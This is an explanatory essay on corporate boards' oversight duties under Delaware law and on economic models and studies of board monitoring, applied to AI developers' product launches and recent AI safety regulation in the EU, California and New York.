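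The business judgment presumption fails if the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. So a board that insists on approving releases also has to inform itself about them.

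### The duty of oversight

The duty of oversight covers problems that directors never discuss because nobody brings them up. It is also called the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that paid about $250 million after federal prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referrals. Stockholders said the directors should have caught this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to have a reporting system that brings it appropriate information in time. He added that directors need not have "detailed information about all aspects of the operation of the enterprise", which would be impossible in a large company.

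The Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It held that directors breach their duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines because employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. AmSouth's directors won because they had set up a reporting system and had not consciously ignored it.

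The court also classed this failure as disloyalty, which matters because a Delaware company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Disloyalty of this kind is hard to prove, because the plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

### Blue Bell's ice cream

For 23 years after Caremark, the duty seemed to require very little of directors. That changed with a case about Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. The company was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, so the leading modern case on what directors must find out concerns a private company. In early 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's products killed three people. The company recalled everything it made, stopped production and laid off more than a third of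 its workers. A stockholder sued the directors.

The lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, an opinion by Chief Justice Strine (2019). At that stage the court had to accept as true the stockholder's factual claims, which drew heavily on Blue Bell's own minutes.

Inspectors had reported problems at the plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into open cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Management knew about these results, but the minutes don't show that the directors did. In April 2014 the board discussed plant operations "briefly" and heard about a good report from the state environmental regulator. In September it heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

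On 13 February 2015, Texas health officials told Blue Bell that they had found listeria in its samples. The board met on 19 February and did not discuss it. The company began a limited recall on 23 February, but the directors did not hear about the problem until 25 February. They left the response to management. In March, as the recall grew, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

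The directors pointed to Blue Bell's sanitation manuals, its audits, the government inspections and management's regular reports on operations. The lower court had agreed that these amounted to a monitoring system, though a poor one. Strine replied that the manuals and inspections were management's business, and that management at any company probably mentions operations at every board meeting. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring management to report on it, and no regular time to discuss it. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing except ice cream.

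That phrase has since become the standard label for safety and compliance risks that a board must monitor because the business depends on handling them well. Even for these risks, the court required only that directors make a good-faith attempt to set up a reasonable monitoring system, and it left the design to them.

Blue Bell's board also hurt the company's owners, by leaving management alone rather than by meddling. The company ran so short of cash that it sold an investor the right to buy 42 percent of it, along with a board seat carrying a third of the votes.

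### Clovis and Boeing

In 2015 Clovis Oncology had no product on the market and was depending on a lung cancer drug. The trial's rules allowed the company to count only confirmed cases of tumours shrinking, but management also reported unconfirmed ones, which made the drug look better. The board had a reporting system, and stockholders alleged that the directors had learned of the inflated figures through it and done nothing. In October 2019 the Court of Chancery let that claim go ahead.

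Boeing's board faced both accusations. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* groups the 2021 Boeing ruling with the cases that followed Blue Bell. The directors received plenty of information about the 737 MAX, but it was mostly about production, cost and sales. They had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and their audit committee concentrated on financial risk. Management decided when to mention safety and passed on mostly favourable information. No regular process brought engineers' concerns about the aircraft to the board.

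The court found that the complaint supported an inference that the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem and hadn't seriously examined whether the aircraft was safe. It allowed the stockholders to pursue the claim. Boeing received $237.5 million in the settlement, which also required many reforms, including a board committee on aerospace safety and separate people as chair and chief executive.

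In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and had not put them back. Stockholders sued again, and the case went to Zurn, the judge who had decided the first one. Zurn dismissed it in August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

The two rulings differed because the board's conduct differed. By 2022 Boeing's directors discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and company rules called for serious incidents to be reported to the directors within 24 hours if practicable. The stockholders listed the reports over 95 pages and argued that nearly every one was a warning the board had ignored. Zurn quoted Boeing's lawyers, who had argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and declined to treat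 thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

Executives sometimes worry that telling a board about a risk makes the directors liable for it. It can if the information shows a clear violation and the board does nothing, as in the Clovis case. But a long paper trail protected Boeing's directors in 2026, after the lack of one had exposed them in 2021.

### Business risk and legal risk

Delaware courts are much stricter about a board's oversight of legal compliance than about its oversight of ordinary business risk, because directors' freedom to take business risks does not extend to breaking the law. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and the Court of Chancery still dismissed the claim that its directors had failed to monitor the risk. Companies make money by taking risks, and a judge who knows how a risk turned out will struggle to judge whether it was sensible beforehand.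 Directors who feared personal liability for every loss would also become too cautious.

The distinction could matter a great deal for AI. Zurn cites a 2022 case holding that, where no law sets a requirement, how much a company spends on preventing crimes against it is a business decision. If people misused an AI developer's chatbot and no statute required better safeguards, its directors could similarly argue that the company made a commercial judgment that turned out badly.

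That argument might not work. Strine described the duty as covering a company's operations and finances as well as its legal compliance, and called food safety Blue Bell's most central "consumer safety and legal compliance issue". But the three leading cases involved food, drugs and aircraft, which all come under detailed regulation, so the cases don't show what a court would do about a dangerous product that broke no law.

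### The imagined chatbot

Suppose testers find, a week before the imagined chatbot's launch, that it sometimes gives dangerous answers to people who mention suicide. A product manager decides that the problem is rare and can wait. The directors hear nothing about the finding or the launch, and a user dies.

A court applying the duty of oversight would look mainly at what oversight arrangements existed before the tests, and would care little whether the directors knew the launch date. If a board committee discussed safety every quarter, and staff had instructions to send it serious findings at once, the directors would very probably not be liable, even though the manager kept this finding from them. If every board paper had been about user numbers and revenue, the case would look much more like Blue Bell. If the finding had reached the directors with a lawyer's warning that the launch would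 be illegal, and they had said nothing, the case would be closer to Clovis.

The duty requires a way for serious safety problems to be reported to the directors, and some effort to keep it working. It doesn't require the board to approve the chatbot, and approval alone wouldn't satisfy it. A board could vote on every product after a presentation about expected sales and still have no way of learning what the testers found.

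In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. An officer's duty covers their own area and can include reporting serious warning signs upwards. An executive in charge of safety who learned of the testers' finding might have to take it to the chief executive or the board.

It is less clear whether the chatbot's safety counts as mission critical. The company depends on its model much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, which supports the argument that it does. But regulation of chatbots is patchier than regulation of food, though it is growing. Since January 2026, for example, California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. If that law covers the product, ignoring the testers creates a legal risk as well as a commercial one.

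By this standard, OpenAI's outside directors probably had no legal right to be told about ChatGPT before its launch unless they had asked. But the skipped review of GPT-4 in India is the kind of event that a reporting system should alert them to.

### How much the duty achieves

Stockholders rarely win these cases. Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law, and judges have repeated the phrase since. Strine's opinion lists several cases that courts dismissed, including one against the directors of General Motors over a safety failure that killed and injured customers. GM had a system for reporting risk to its board, and the plaintiffs' argument that it should have had a better one was not enough to avoid dismissal.

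Many claims fail before a court properly considers what the directors did. The right to sue belongs to the company, so a stockholder who wants to sue on its behalf must usually show that the board can't decide impartially whether to do so. In the Blue Bell case, the stockholder had to show this for directors holding eight of the 15 votes. The lower court found that directors holding seven were too close to the chief executive's family. The Supreme Court added an eighth vote, that of a retired finance chief who owed the family his career and had a college building named after him through its fundraising.

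A private AI company has fewer potential plaintiffs than a listed one, and its large investors may not want to sue directors they chose. Any damages from such a suit go to the company, so the family of the imagined chatbot's user would have to bring a separate case.

Critics can therefore argue that the duty rewards paperwork. Boeing's board papers for 2023 reported that efforts to stop workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". A few months later, an aircraft lost a door plug after workers reinstalled it without bolts, an inspection or a record of the removal. Zurn answered that management was visibly working on the certification problem and the reports hadn't called for the board to step in. That is a defensible reading of a rule about bad faith.

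Shapira (2022) is more optimistic and argues that courts have become more willing to call a compliance risk mission critical and to examine the board's response more closely. Boeing's 2021 settlement supports this, since it changed the board's practices without a trial. The 2026 dismissal doesn't contradict it, since Boeing's directors won because they had built the kind of system that had been found missing in the earlier case. The threat of a lawsuit seems fairly good at getting boards to set up safety reporting but poor at making them act on the reports.

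In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) argue that legislators should go further and require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. This would establish in advance that AI safety deserves the board's attention, and it would cover harms that break no law. It would not guarantee that the committee understood the reports it received. A door plug came off a Boeing plane even though many members of Boeing's safety committee had engineering and aviation experience.

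### Charities and public benefit corporations

Section 141 also applies to a nonprofit corporation such as the OpenAI Foundation, unless its charter provides otherwise. But a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission, as Schizer told the jury in Musk's case.

A charitable purpose arguably widens what directors need to know. An ordinary company's board can treat a legal but harmful product as a business risk, but if a charity exists to make AI benefit humanity, a harmful product goes against that purpose. Its directors could not judge whether it is fulfilling its purpose from a report that covers only revenue and legal compliance.

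When there are no stockholders who could sue, the state attorney general is the main enforcer. The attorney general can go to court or negotiate terms, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California did with OpenAI in 2025. A regulator can demand specific arrangements that a stockholder would struggle to get from a judge.

Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh profit, its stated public purpose, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. They can hardly do this without knowing something about how releases affect people outside the company. Delaware also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, which means someone has to collect evidence for the report.

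Directors still face little legal pressure. Courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could have made. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the public benefit, and stockholders generally can only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, a smaller stake worth at least $2 million. Fan and Nguyen ask whether AI start-ups that write public goals into their structures may neglect ordinary governance. The concern is fair, because a public purpose in the charter doesn't ensure that the board receives good reports.

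### AI-specific rules in Europe, California and New York

Lawmakers have started to write rules for the most capable models, and these cover boards in more detail than Delaware law does. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories agree to make somebody responsible for overseeing how the company handles risk. The code suggests a committee of the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, should assure that committee or body that the company's risk procedures are adequate.

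The code also requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time it goes on the market. But it does not require them to notify their boards before the release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set threshold of computing power. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how their internal governance ensures that staff carry out the procedures. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

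SB 53 mentions directors in its whistleblower provisions. Large developers must let staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. At least once a quarter, they must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive it. OpenAI's outside directors had no such channel in 2023. But this channel depends on an employee deciding to complain, and a quarterly report may arrive well after the release it concerns.

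New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, though developers will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It too requires developers to publish frameworks and report to the government, and lets each company decide what to tell its directors about a launch.

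None of the three requires a company to tell its board about a release beforehand or get its approval. They could still change what directors need to know, because they turn some safety promises into legal obligations. In 2023, skipping the Deployment Safety Board broke OpenAI's own procedure. If a large developer now skips a review it promised in its published framework, it may be breaking California law, and its directors would find it much harder to call that an ordinary business risk.

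## Why closer monitoring can leave a board less informed: the theory

The law leaves companies to decide most of what directors hear about a launch, so what directors learn depends heavily on what the chief executive chooses to tell them. Some economists who have modelled that choice conclude that a board that is quick to overrule the chief executive may be told less, and may then advise and monitor less well.

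### The friendly board

Adams and Ferreira (2007) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. They assume that chief executives like being in control. Monitoring by the board threatens that control, while its advice makes the company more valuable and leaves decisions to the chief executive. A board monitors and advises better when it knows more, but it depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows about the company.

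Monitoring goes beyond checking in Adams and Ferreira's model, where a board that monitors successfully takes over the decision and imposes the project it prefers.

Shareholders first choose how independent a board to elect. Independence here means how willing directors are to oppose the chief executive. Executives with board seats are reluctant to do so because their careers depend on the chief executive. The company then faces an unusual decision, and the chief executive learns something about it that the directors may not know. The chief executive either tells them or keeps quiet. The directors then do their own research and decide how hard to monitor. Finally, either the board takes control and picks the project, or the chief executive keeps control and the board can only advise.

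A launch date can illustrate the theory, though the example isn't from the paper. Suppose one date would be best for shareholders, but the chief executive would like to launch a few weeks earlier. Nobody knows the best date at first, and finding it takes both the chief executive's knowledge of the product and the directors' outside experience. The directors have time to research only one product, so if they don't know which one is coming, their research is wasted and their advice is worthless.

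Even an informed board gives imperfect advice. The directors expect the chief executive to launch earlier than any date they suggest, so they are tempted to suggest a later date than the one they actually prefer. Because the chief executive knows this, the directors can credibly recommend a rough period, such as the spring, but not an exact date, such as 12 April.

Let U be the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, and u the smaller uncertainty that remains after it. Let b be the value the chief executive puts on staying in control, and p the amount by which sharing information raises the chance that the board takes over. The chief executive shares the information if

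(U − u) + p × u ≥ p × b

The term U − u is the benefit of better advice. The term p × u is a smaller benefit, which arises because the chief executive would prefer the board to be well informed if it is going to take over. The right-hand side is the expected loss of control.

A more independent board has a higher p. In the model, p equals I × u, where I measures independence on a scale from 0 to 1. If b is larger than u, the chief executive stops sharing information once I exceeds (U − u) / (u × (b − u)). Beyond that point the directors can still take over a decision, but they do so less often, and without the chief executive's information they have to guess and can't give useful advice.

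Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, but not always. If the chief executive cares little about control, even a fully independent board hears everything, and shareholders get the best possible result. If the chief executive cares a great deal, a board friendly enough to hear the information might be too weak to be worth having, so shareholders may prefer a fully independent board that hears nothing from the chief executive. Shareholders do better with a friendlier board between these two extremes, and also when directors have almost no other way to learn about the company.

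That last condition describes many directors of AI companies. But shareholders could also give those directors other ways to learn about the company, and Adams and Ferreira conclude that independence improves governance only if access to information improves too. Altman's silence about ChatGPT would fit their model, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that nobody at OpenAI expected the product to matter.

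### A worked example

Suppose a chief executive gains 10 from the board's advice about a launch. Telling the directors also lets them overrule the launch, in which case the chief executive loses 20. If an informed board overrules with probability p, the expected loss is 20p. The chief executive shares the information only if 20p is below 10, so p must be below 0.5.

With a lenient board, whose p is 0.4, the expected loss is 8. The chief executive comes out 2 ahead by sharing, and does so. With a strict board, whose p is 0.6, the expected loss is 12, so the chief executive says nothing. The strict board then never overrules a launch, because it doesn't know about any. (Adams and Ferreira's uninformed board does still intervene sometimes. Setting the chance at zero keeps the arithmetic simple.)

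Now suppose the company requires the chief executive to notify the board of every launch. The strict board then hears about all of them and overrules 60 percent. The chief executive is 2 worse off than when staying silent, but is no longer allowed to stay silent.

Finally, suppose that each launch the board overrules would have done 50 of harm to people outside the company.

| Board | Does it hear of the launch? | Chance that it overrules | Expected harm averted |
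| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient, voluntary notice | Yes | 0.4 | 20 |
| Strict, voluntary notice | No | 0 | 0 |
| Strict, compulsory notice | Yes | 0.6 | 30 |

The lenient board protects outsiders better than the strict one when notice is voluntary, and worse when notice is compulsory. This assumes the launches should have been stopped. If each would have earned the company more than 50, stopping them would destroy value on balance, and a stricter board would destroy more.

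The company could also get the chief executive to inform the strict board by making its intervention less painful. If the chief executive lost 15 instead of 20 when a launch was overruled, the expected loss at p = 0.6 would be 9, and the chief executive would do better by sharing. Adams and Ferreira think part of the loss is lost authority, especially if people find out that the chief executive isn't really in charge. So directors who privately ask for three more weeks of testing may be told more than directors who vote a launch down in front of the staff, even if both groups intervene equally often.

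### Initiative

Executives who expect the board to overrule them may also put less work into finding new products. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board can have the right to stop any launch and still approve whatever management proposes, because it knows too little to choose anything better.

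In their model, a subordinate works to find a good project while a superior works to learn about the options. A superior who learns enough picks the project she prefers, so the subordinate benefits from searching only when she hasn't. If she is informed half the time, the reward for searching falls by half. The subordinate then searches less and the organization has fewer good projects to choose from, so a superior can be better off if she is too busy to look closely.

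Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997), in *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, make a similar argument about owners. Tight shareholder control can be the right response once a project exists, but the prospect of it discourages managers from showing initiative in the first place. Having many small shareholders gives a company some protection, because they can't easily interfere. A private company with a few large investors usually lacks that protection.

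These arguments apply when a superior takes over decisions and nobody knows beforehand what the right decision is. But Aghion and Tirole point out that closer checking makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes. Skipping a required safety review is also a known wrong, so a board that asks for proof of each review gives executives no reason to invent fewer products, apart from the time it takes to supply the proof.

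Aghion and Tirole also describe ways for a superior to keep control while discouraging less initiative. A superior who expects to deal with many proposals can build a reputation for intervening only when a project would do real damage. Or she can let projects start without permission and stop the worst of them later, though stopping a project midway is expensive. This second approach could work for a chatbot, which the company can withdraw after launch, but not for model weights, which it can't recall once they are released.

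Urgency gives subordinates more real authority, whether or not the superior intends it. If a product will soon be out of date, every week of investigation reduces its profits, so the superior looks briefly and approves. An executive with a doubtful project might therefore be tempted to bring it to the board late, although the delay can itself make directors suspicious.

### Tolerating failure and hearing bad news

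*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) is about how to reward people for trying things that will probably fail. In each of the model's two periods, a manager can repeat a known method or try a new one that looks worse at first but might turn out better. Suppose, for illustration, that the known method works half the time, and that one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 70 percent. The new method is then worth trying even if its initial chance is only 42 percent, because the manager can go back to the known method if it fails.

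A manager whose pay depends on immediate results won't try an untested approach. Manso shows that the best contract tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Under that contract, a manager who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse. The threat of dismissal discourages laziness but also pushes managers towards the conventional choice, so it can help or hurt. *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a compatible finding that innovation in listed companies did best under boards that concentrated on strategic advice.

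None of this requires an uninformed board, because directors can know exactly how badly an experiment is going without punishing anyone for it. Manso finds that timely feedback is essential to motivating innovation, and somebody has to follow the results closely to give it.

Manso's case for tolerating failure doesn't extend to failures that harm users, though. In his model, failure means low output, and the person paying the manager bears the loss, as when nobody uses a new chatbot. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its users bear the loss.

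Directors also want early warning that a project is in trouble, and Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, explain why getting it can make managers harder to motivate. In their model, a manager works on a project, privately learns how likely it is to succeed, and reports to a superior. If the superior won't do anything that changes the outcome, she can get an honest report without paying extra for it. If she responds to bad news by cancelling the project, she never learns how it would have ended, which would have been her best evidence of how hard the manager worked. To get the warning, she has to pay managers who warn her more than those who fail without warning, though less than those who succeed. That weakens the incentive to work hard.

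In Levitt and Snyder's model, the superior does best if she promises in advance not to cancel some projects that she expects to lose money. A board could reasonably make that promise about commercial flops, but not about launches that it expects to hurt people. It could more easily adopt the point about pay, so that an employee who reports alarming test results before a launch is better off than one who hides them and hopes the launch goes well.

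### Boards that count harm to outsiders

In most of these models, the standard for a board is its effect on the company's value. In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders care only about how close the chosen project is to the most profitable one. Directors share that goal but also want to avoid the effort of monitoring. The conclusion that a friendly board can be best therefore means best for shareholders. A profitable launch counts as a success in this model even if it injures people outside the company.

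Adams and Ferreira extend the model to boards with other aims, but only aims between the shareholders' and the chief executive's. Within that range, directors whose aims are closer to the chief executive's give better advice but monitor less well.

A board bound to a public mission may have aims outside the range between the chief executive's and the shareholders'. Say the chief executive wants to launch in March, shareholders would do best with April, and the directors prefer June because they are worried about misuse. Adams and Ferreira's formulas, extended to this case, imply a worse problem. Because the directors' aims are further from the chief executive's, they give vaguer advice and monitor harder, which gives the chief executive more reason to withhold information. Such a board could become friendlier to the chief executive only by giving up part of its mission, so it has a stronger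 case than an ordinary board for requiring notice of launches.

### What a notice rule leaves to the chief executive

Adams and Ferreira assumed that a board could not punish a chief executive for withholding information. They reasoned that directors spend little time at the company and may not know what information they need.

That assumption suits test results better than launches. On Wednesday everybody can see that the imagined chatbot is live, and any director can check whether a notice came first, but only the testing team can see the worrying result that the notice left out. A chief executive who would rather have said nothing can obey the rule with two dull sentences about a new website feature.

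In the worked example, with compulsory notice, the strict board averted 30 in harm to outsiders and the lenient board averted 20. If thin notices cause the strict board to miss a third of the launches it would have stopped, its chance of overruling falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and it averts no more harm than the lenient board. If it misses half, it averts only 15, and fully informed lenient directors would have protected outsiders better. Thin notices would also deprive the chief executive of some useful advice, but one who fears a veto may accept that.

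The company can limit this by specifying what a notice must contain: who will be able to use the product, what the testers found, who signed off, and which problems remain. The directors can also ask for the test report itself and question the person who wrote it. They then depend less on the chief executive's goodwill, which weakens Adams and Ferreira's case for a friendly board. Adams and Ferreira also expect directors with more hard information to intervene more, partly because they fear liability if they approve a decision without scrutiny. Executives who resist detailed notices because they expect interference may well be right, even if the interference turns out to be justified.

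### The same information serves guidance and governance

Guidance and governance are much harder to separate in what directors are told than in who makes the decision. A chief executive can't give directors a test report only for advice, because once they have read it they can also act on it. Founders may tell the investor KP Reddy so much partly because they don't expect him to overrule them.

The power to overrule can also make directors' advice less believable. *Words Speak Louder Without Actions* (Levit, 2019) models a superior who knows more than her subordinate about the company's prospects, and a subordinate who prefers projects that are too big. The superior is tempted to understate the prospects to hold the subordinate back. If she can also shrink the project, the subordinate proposes an even bigger one to allow for the cut. That gives her a reason to understate the prospects further,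 so the subordinate believes her less. In the chatbot's case, the chief executive might propose launching in 40 countries in the hope of ending up with 20, and then discount the directors' warnings as bargaining. Levit finds that the damage is greatest when intervening is easy or the two sides want very different things, and that the superior can be worse off with the power to intervene than without it.

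Chen (2008), in *The Monitoring and Advisory Functions of Corporate Boards*, argues that advising a chief executive makes it harder for a board to monitor them. A board normally judges a chief executive by the company's results. Once the directors have shaped the plan, the results also reflect their own ability, so they can't easily tell whether to replace the chief executive, who then has less reason to behave well. Adams and Ferreira think that shareholders never lose by having a board that advises, but Chen thinks that a board should advise only if its advice is good enough to make up for the weaker monitoring. On Chen's reasoning, consulting directors about a launch carries a risk that only notifying them does not, because directors who helped to plan the launch will later have to judge their own work.

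One response is to have different people advise and monitor the chief executive. Many German companies do this with a management board and a separate supervisory board. In Adams and Ferreira's model of this arrangement, the chief executive always confides in the management board, which can only advise. The supervisory board can overrule the chief executive, so a chief executive who values control highly tells it nothing. If that attachment to control is strong enough, shareholders can still prefer this arrangement to a single board, because the management board's advice stays good. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can serve a similar purpose within a single board. But a committee set up only to monitor launches would have no advice to offer in exchange for information, so it would need a right to notice even more than an ordinary board does.

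## Studies of listed companies: monitoring, advice and performance

Economists have mostly tested these theories on listed companies. These companies publish who sits on each board committee, what they pay the chief executive and what they spend on research, but not when directors heard about a product. The studies that people cite against board involvement therefore measure things that are easier to count, such as how many committees each director sits on, and applying their results to a launch takes some care.

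### Boards that concentrate on monitoring

The main evidence that heavy monitoring hurts companies is *The costs of intense board monitoring*, by Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011). They found that boards devoted to monitoring were better at checking executives, but their companies made worse acquisitions, innovated less and were worth less. The same researchers describe this work for managers in an MIT Sloan Management Review article on innovation and board oversight, so that article isn't separate evidence.

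A large US listed company usually has three monitoring committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the compensation committee sets executives' pay, and the nominating committee picks candidates for the board. Faleye and his co-authors call a board "monitoring intensive" if most of its independent directors sit on at least two of the three. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, from 1998 to 2006.

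*Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (2009), an earlier version of the study, gives most of the effect sizes. It covers 2,051 companies, excluding financial companies and utilities, which have their own regulators. About 57 percent of the boards met the definition of "intense" monitoring, so the term describes most boards in the study.

| Outcome | Companies with monitoring-intensive boards, compared with the rest |
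| --- | --- |
| Replacing the chief executive | After an unusually bad year for the shares, the chance of a change rose by 3.3 percentage points, against 1.2 elsewhere. |
| Excess pay | The chief executive's pay, beyond what the company's size, results and risk would predict, was about 4.6 percent lower. |
| Earnings management | Accounting adjustments that executives can use to distort profits were smaller by 0.3 percent of assets, against an average of 4.4 percent. |
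| Acquisitions | The buyer's shares did 1.5 percentage points worse over the three days around the announcement. |
| Innovation | Companies spent less on research and received fewer patents, and fewer of their patents were influential. |
| Company value | Market value relative to the book value of assets was about 5.4 percent lower. |

The innovation results come from the published study, and the rest come from the 2009 version. The acquisition result covers 776 deals worth at least $150 million each. Buyers' shares fell an average of 0.75 percent when they announced a deal, so a further 1.5 points is a large drop. The pay result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers found no effect on salaries and bonuses and no sign that pay followed performance more closely.

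The loss of value was much larger at complex companies. The researchers scored each company's complexity by how many businesses and regions it operated in, how much it spent on research, and how small a share of its assets was in buildings and equipment. Having a monitoring-intensive board lowered a company's value ratio by about 6 percent of the average ratio if the company was at the 75th percentile of complexity, and by about 1 percent if it was at the 25th. In the published study, the researchers conclude that the harm most clearly outweighed the benefits where operations were complex, or where acquisitions or innovation were major sources of value.

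An AI developer spends heavily on research, so on this evidence it should worry more than most companies about losing good advice from its board. But a developer that owns its data centres may not count as complex on every part of the scale, because it has a lot of equipment.

The estimated loss was also more than twice as large on boards with seven directors as on boards with ten. It nearly disappeared when at least one independent director with more than a year on the board sat on none of the three committees. A company that wants a committee to monitor launches could therefore keep some experienced directors off it.

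The researchers suggest two ways monitoring could do harm. First, it could take up too much of directors' time. Faleye told Bentley University that directors on several oversight committees "may be stretched too thin" to give good strategic advice. Second, according to the researchers' summary of *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring*, a chief executive who doesn't feel the board's support will choose safe, routine projects over risky ones. The result about uncommitted directors fits the first explanation better, because freeing one director from monitoring leaves the rest of the board monitoring as closely as before and shouldn't do much to reassure a nervous chief executive.

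If the problem is time, two pages about a forthcoming chatbot would do little harm, while a vote on every product could do a lot. If the problem is fear, the harm depends on how directors react to what they read. The study can't settle this, because its measure doesn't correspond to any of the five levels of involvement in a launch. Whether a director sits on the audit and compensation committees doesn't show whether they knew about next week's product or voted on it.

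### Did the strict boards cause the losses?

Suppose a company's main product fails. Its value falls, investors demand tighter oversight, and the board gives its independent directors more committee work. Anyone comparing companies afterwards would find that this one has a strict board and a low value, even though the board didn't cause the failure.

Both could also have a common cause. Small boards have fewer people to fill their committees, and about 66 percent of the smaller boards in the sample were monitoring intensive, compared with 42 percent of the larger ones. The researchers adjusted for board size, profits, industry and many other factors, but they couldn't adjust for things they couldn't measure, such as whether investors had already lost faith in the management.

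Faleye and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they replaced each board's current committee structure in their analysis with the earliest one on record, from 1998 to 2000. The earlier structure was still linked to company value in later years, and the estimated loss grew slightly. This makes it unlikely that the results merely reflect companies reacting to a bad year. The test is less useful for ruling out long-running trouble, since a company that was struggling in 1998 and had tightened its board in response could easily still be struggling in 2003.

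The second remedy was a technique called instrumental variables. It involves finding something that affects how strictly a board monitors but has no other connection to the company's value, then using only the differences in monitoring that it explains. The researchers chose the size of a company's committees and the share of independent directors on its board, both in 1998.

With this method, the estimated loss became twelve times larger, at about 65 percent of the average company's value ratio. It is hard to believe that giving directors a second committee destroys more than half of a company's value. More likely, committee size and independence in 1998 are related to later value for other reasons, perhaps because they partly reflect the company's age or its founder's power. A standard check on the two instruments found no problem, but it mainly tests whether they give consistent results,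 which they could do even if both were flawed.

The paper's better argument is that the loss associated with strict boards is larger at complex companies, where advice matters most, which should not be the case if strict boards were only a symptom of trouble. This gives its explanation some support but is not decisive, because the value of research-heavy companies may also swing more when things go wrong. The paper acknowledges that nobody can completely exclude these problems without a controlled experiment. The association looks solid, but how much of it the boards cause is a guess, so the 5.4 percent should not be used to estimate what a safety committee would cost.

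### When regulators changed the rules

A change in the law comes closer to an experiment, because companies don't choose when their boards have to monitor more. After the accounting scandals around 2001, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules gave independent directors much more of the monitoring work. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the share of S&P 1500 companies with monitoring-intensive boards rose from 48 percent in 2000 to 65 percent in 2004. In a sample of 40 very large companies, the three committees together held 12 meetings a year in 2000 and 19 in 2011. Some companies already met the new rules, so researchers can compare them with those that had to change.

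Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas made this comparison in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010). They found that adding outside directors improved performance when outsiders could easily learn about the company, and worsened it when information was hard to get. They judged how hard it was to get information partly by how many stock analysts followed a company and how far apart the analysts' forecasts were.

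This result is probably the most relevant finding for private AI developers in the research on listed companies. Few analysts follow a private company, and its most important facts concern unreleased models that outsiders can't examine. The evidence suggests that independent directors at such a company could easily do harm if they have to act on little information. Adams and Ferreira's model has a similar implication. But the study measured how hard companies are for outsiders to understand in general, and didn't compare boards that received notice of launches with boards that didn't.

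Manso, whose model recommends tolerating early failure, also used the rule changes, with Balsmeier and Fleming, to test how independent boards affect innovation in *Independent boards and innovation* (2017). Companies that moved to a majority of independent directors took out more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often in total. But the companies concentrated on familiar and crowded areas of technology. The extra citations came mostly from moderately successful patents, and the number of very highly cited ones barely changed.

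This result differs from the decline in patents that Faleye and his co-authors found, but the two studies measure different things, since a board can gain independent directors without giving each of them more committee work. If the rule-change study is right, independent boards make companies more productive and more conventional. An AI developer with such a board might improve its existing products regularly and run fewer unusual experiments, which could be good or bad depending on the experiments.

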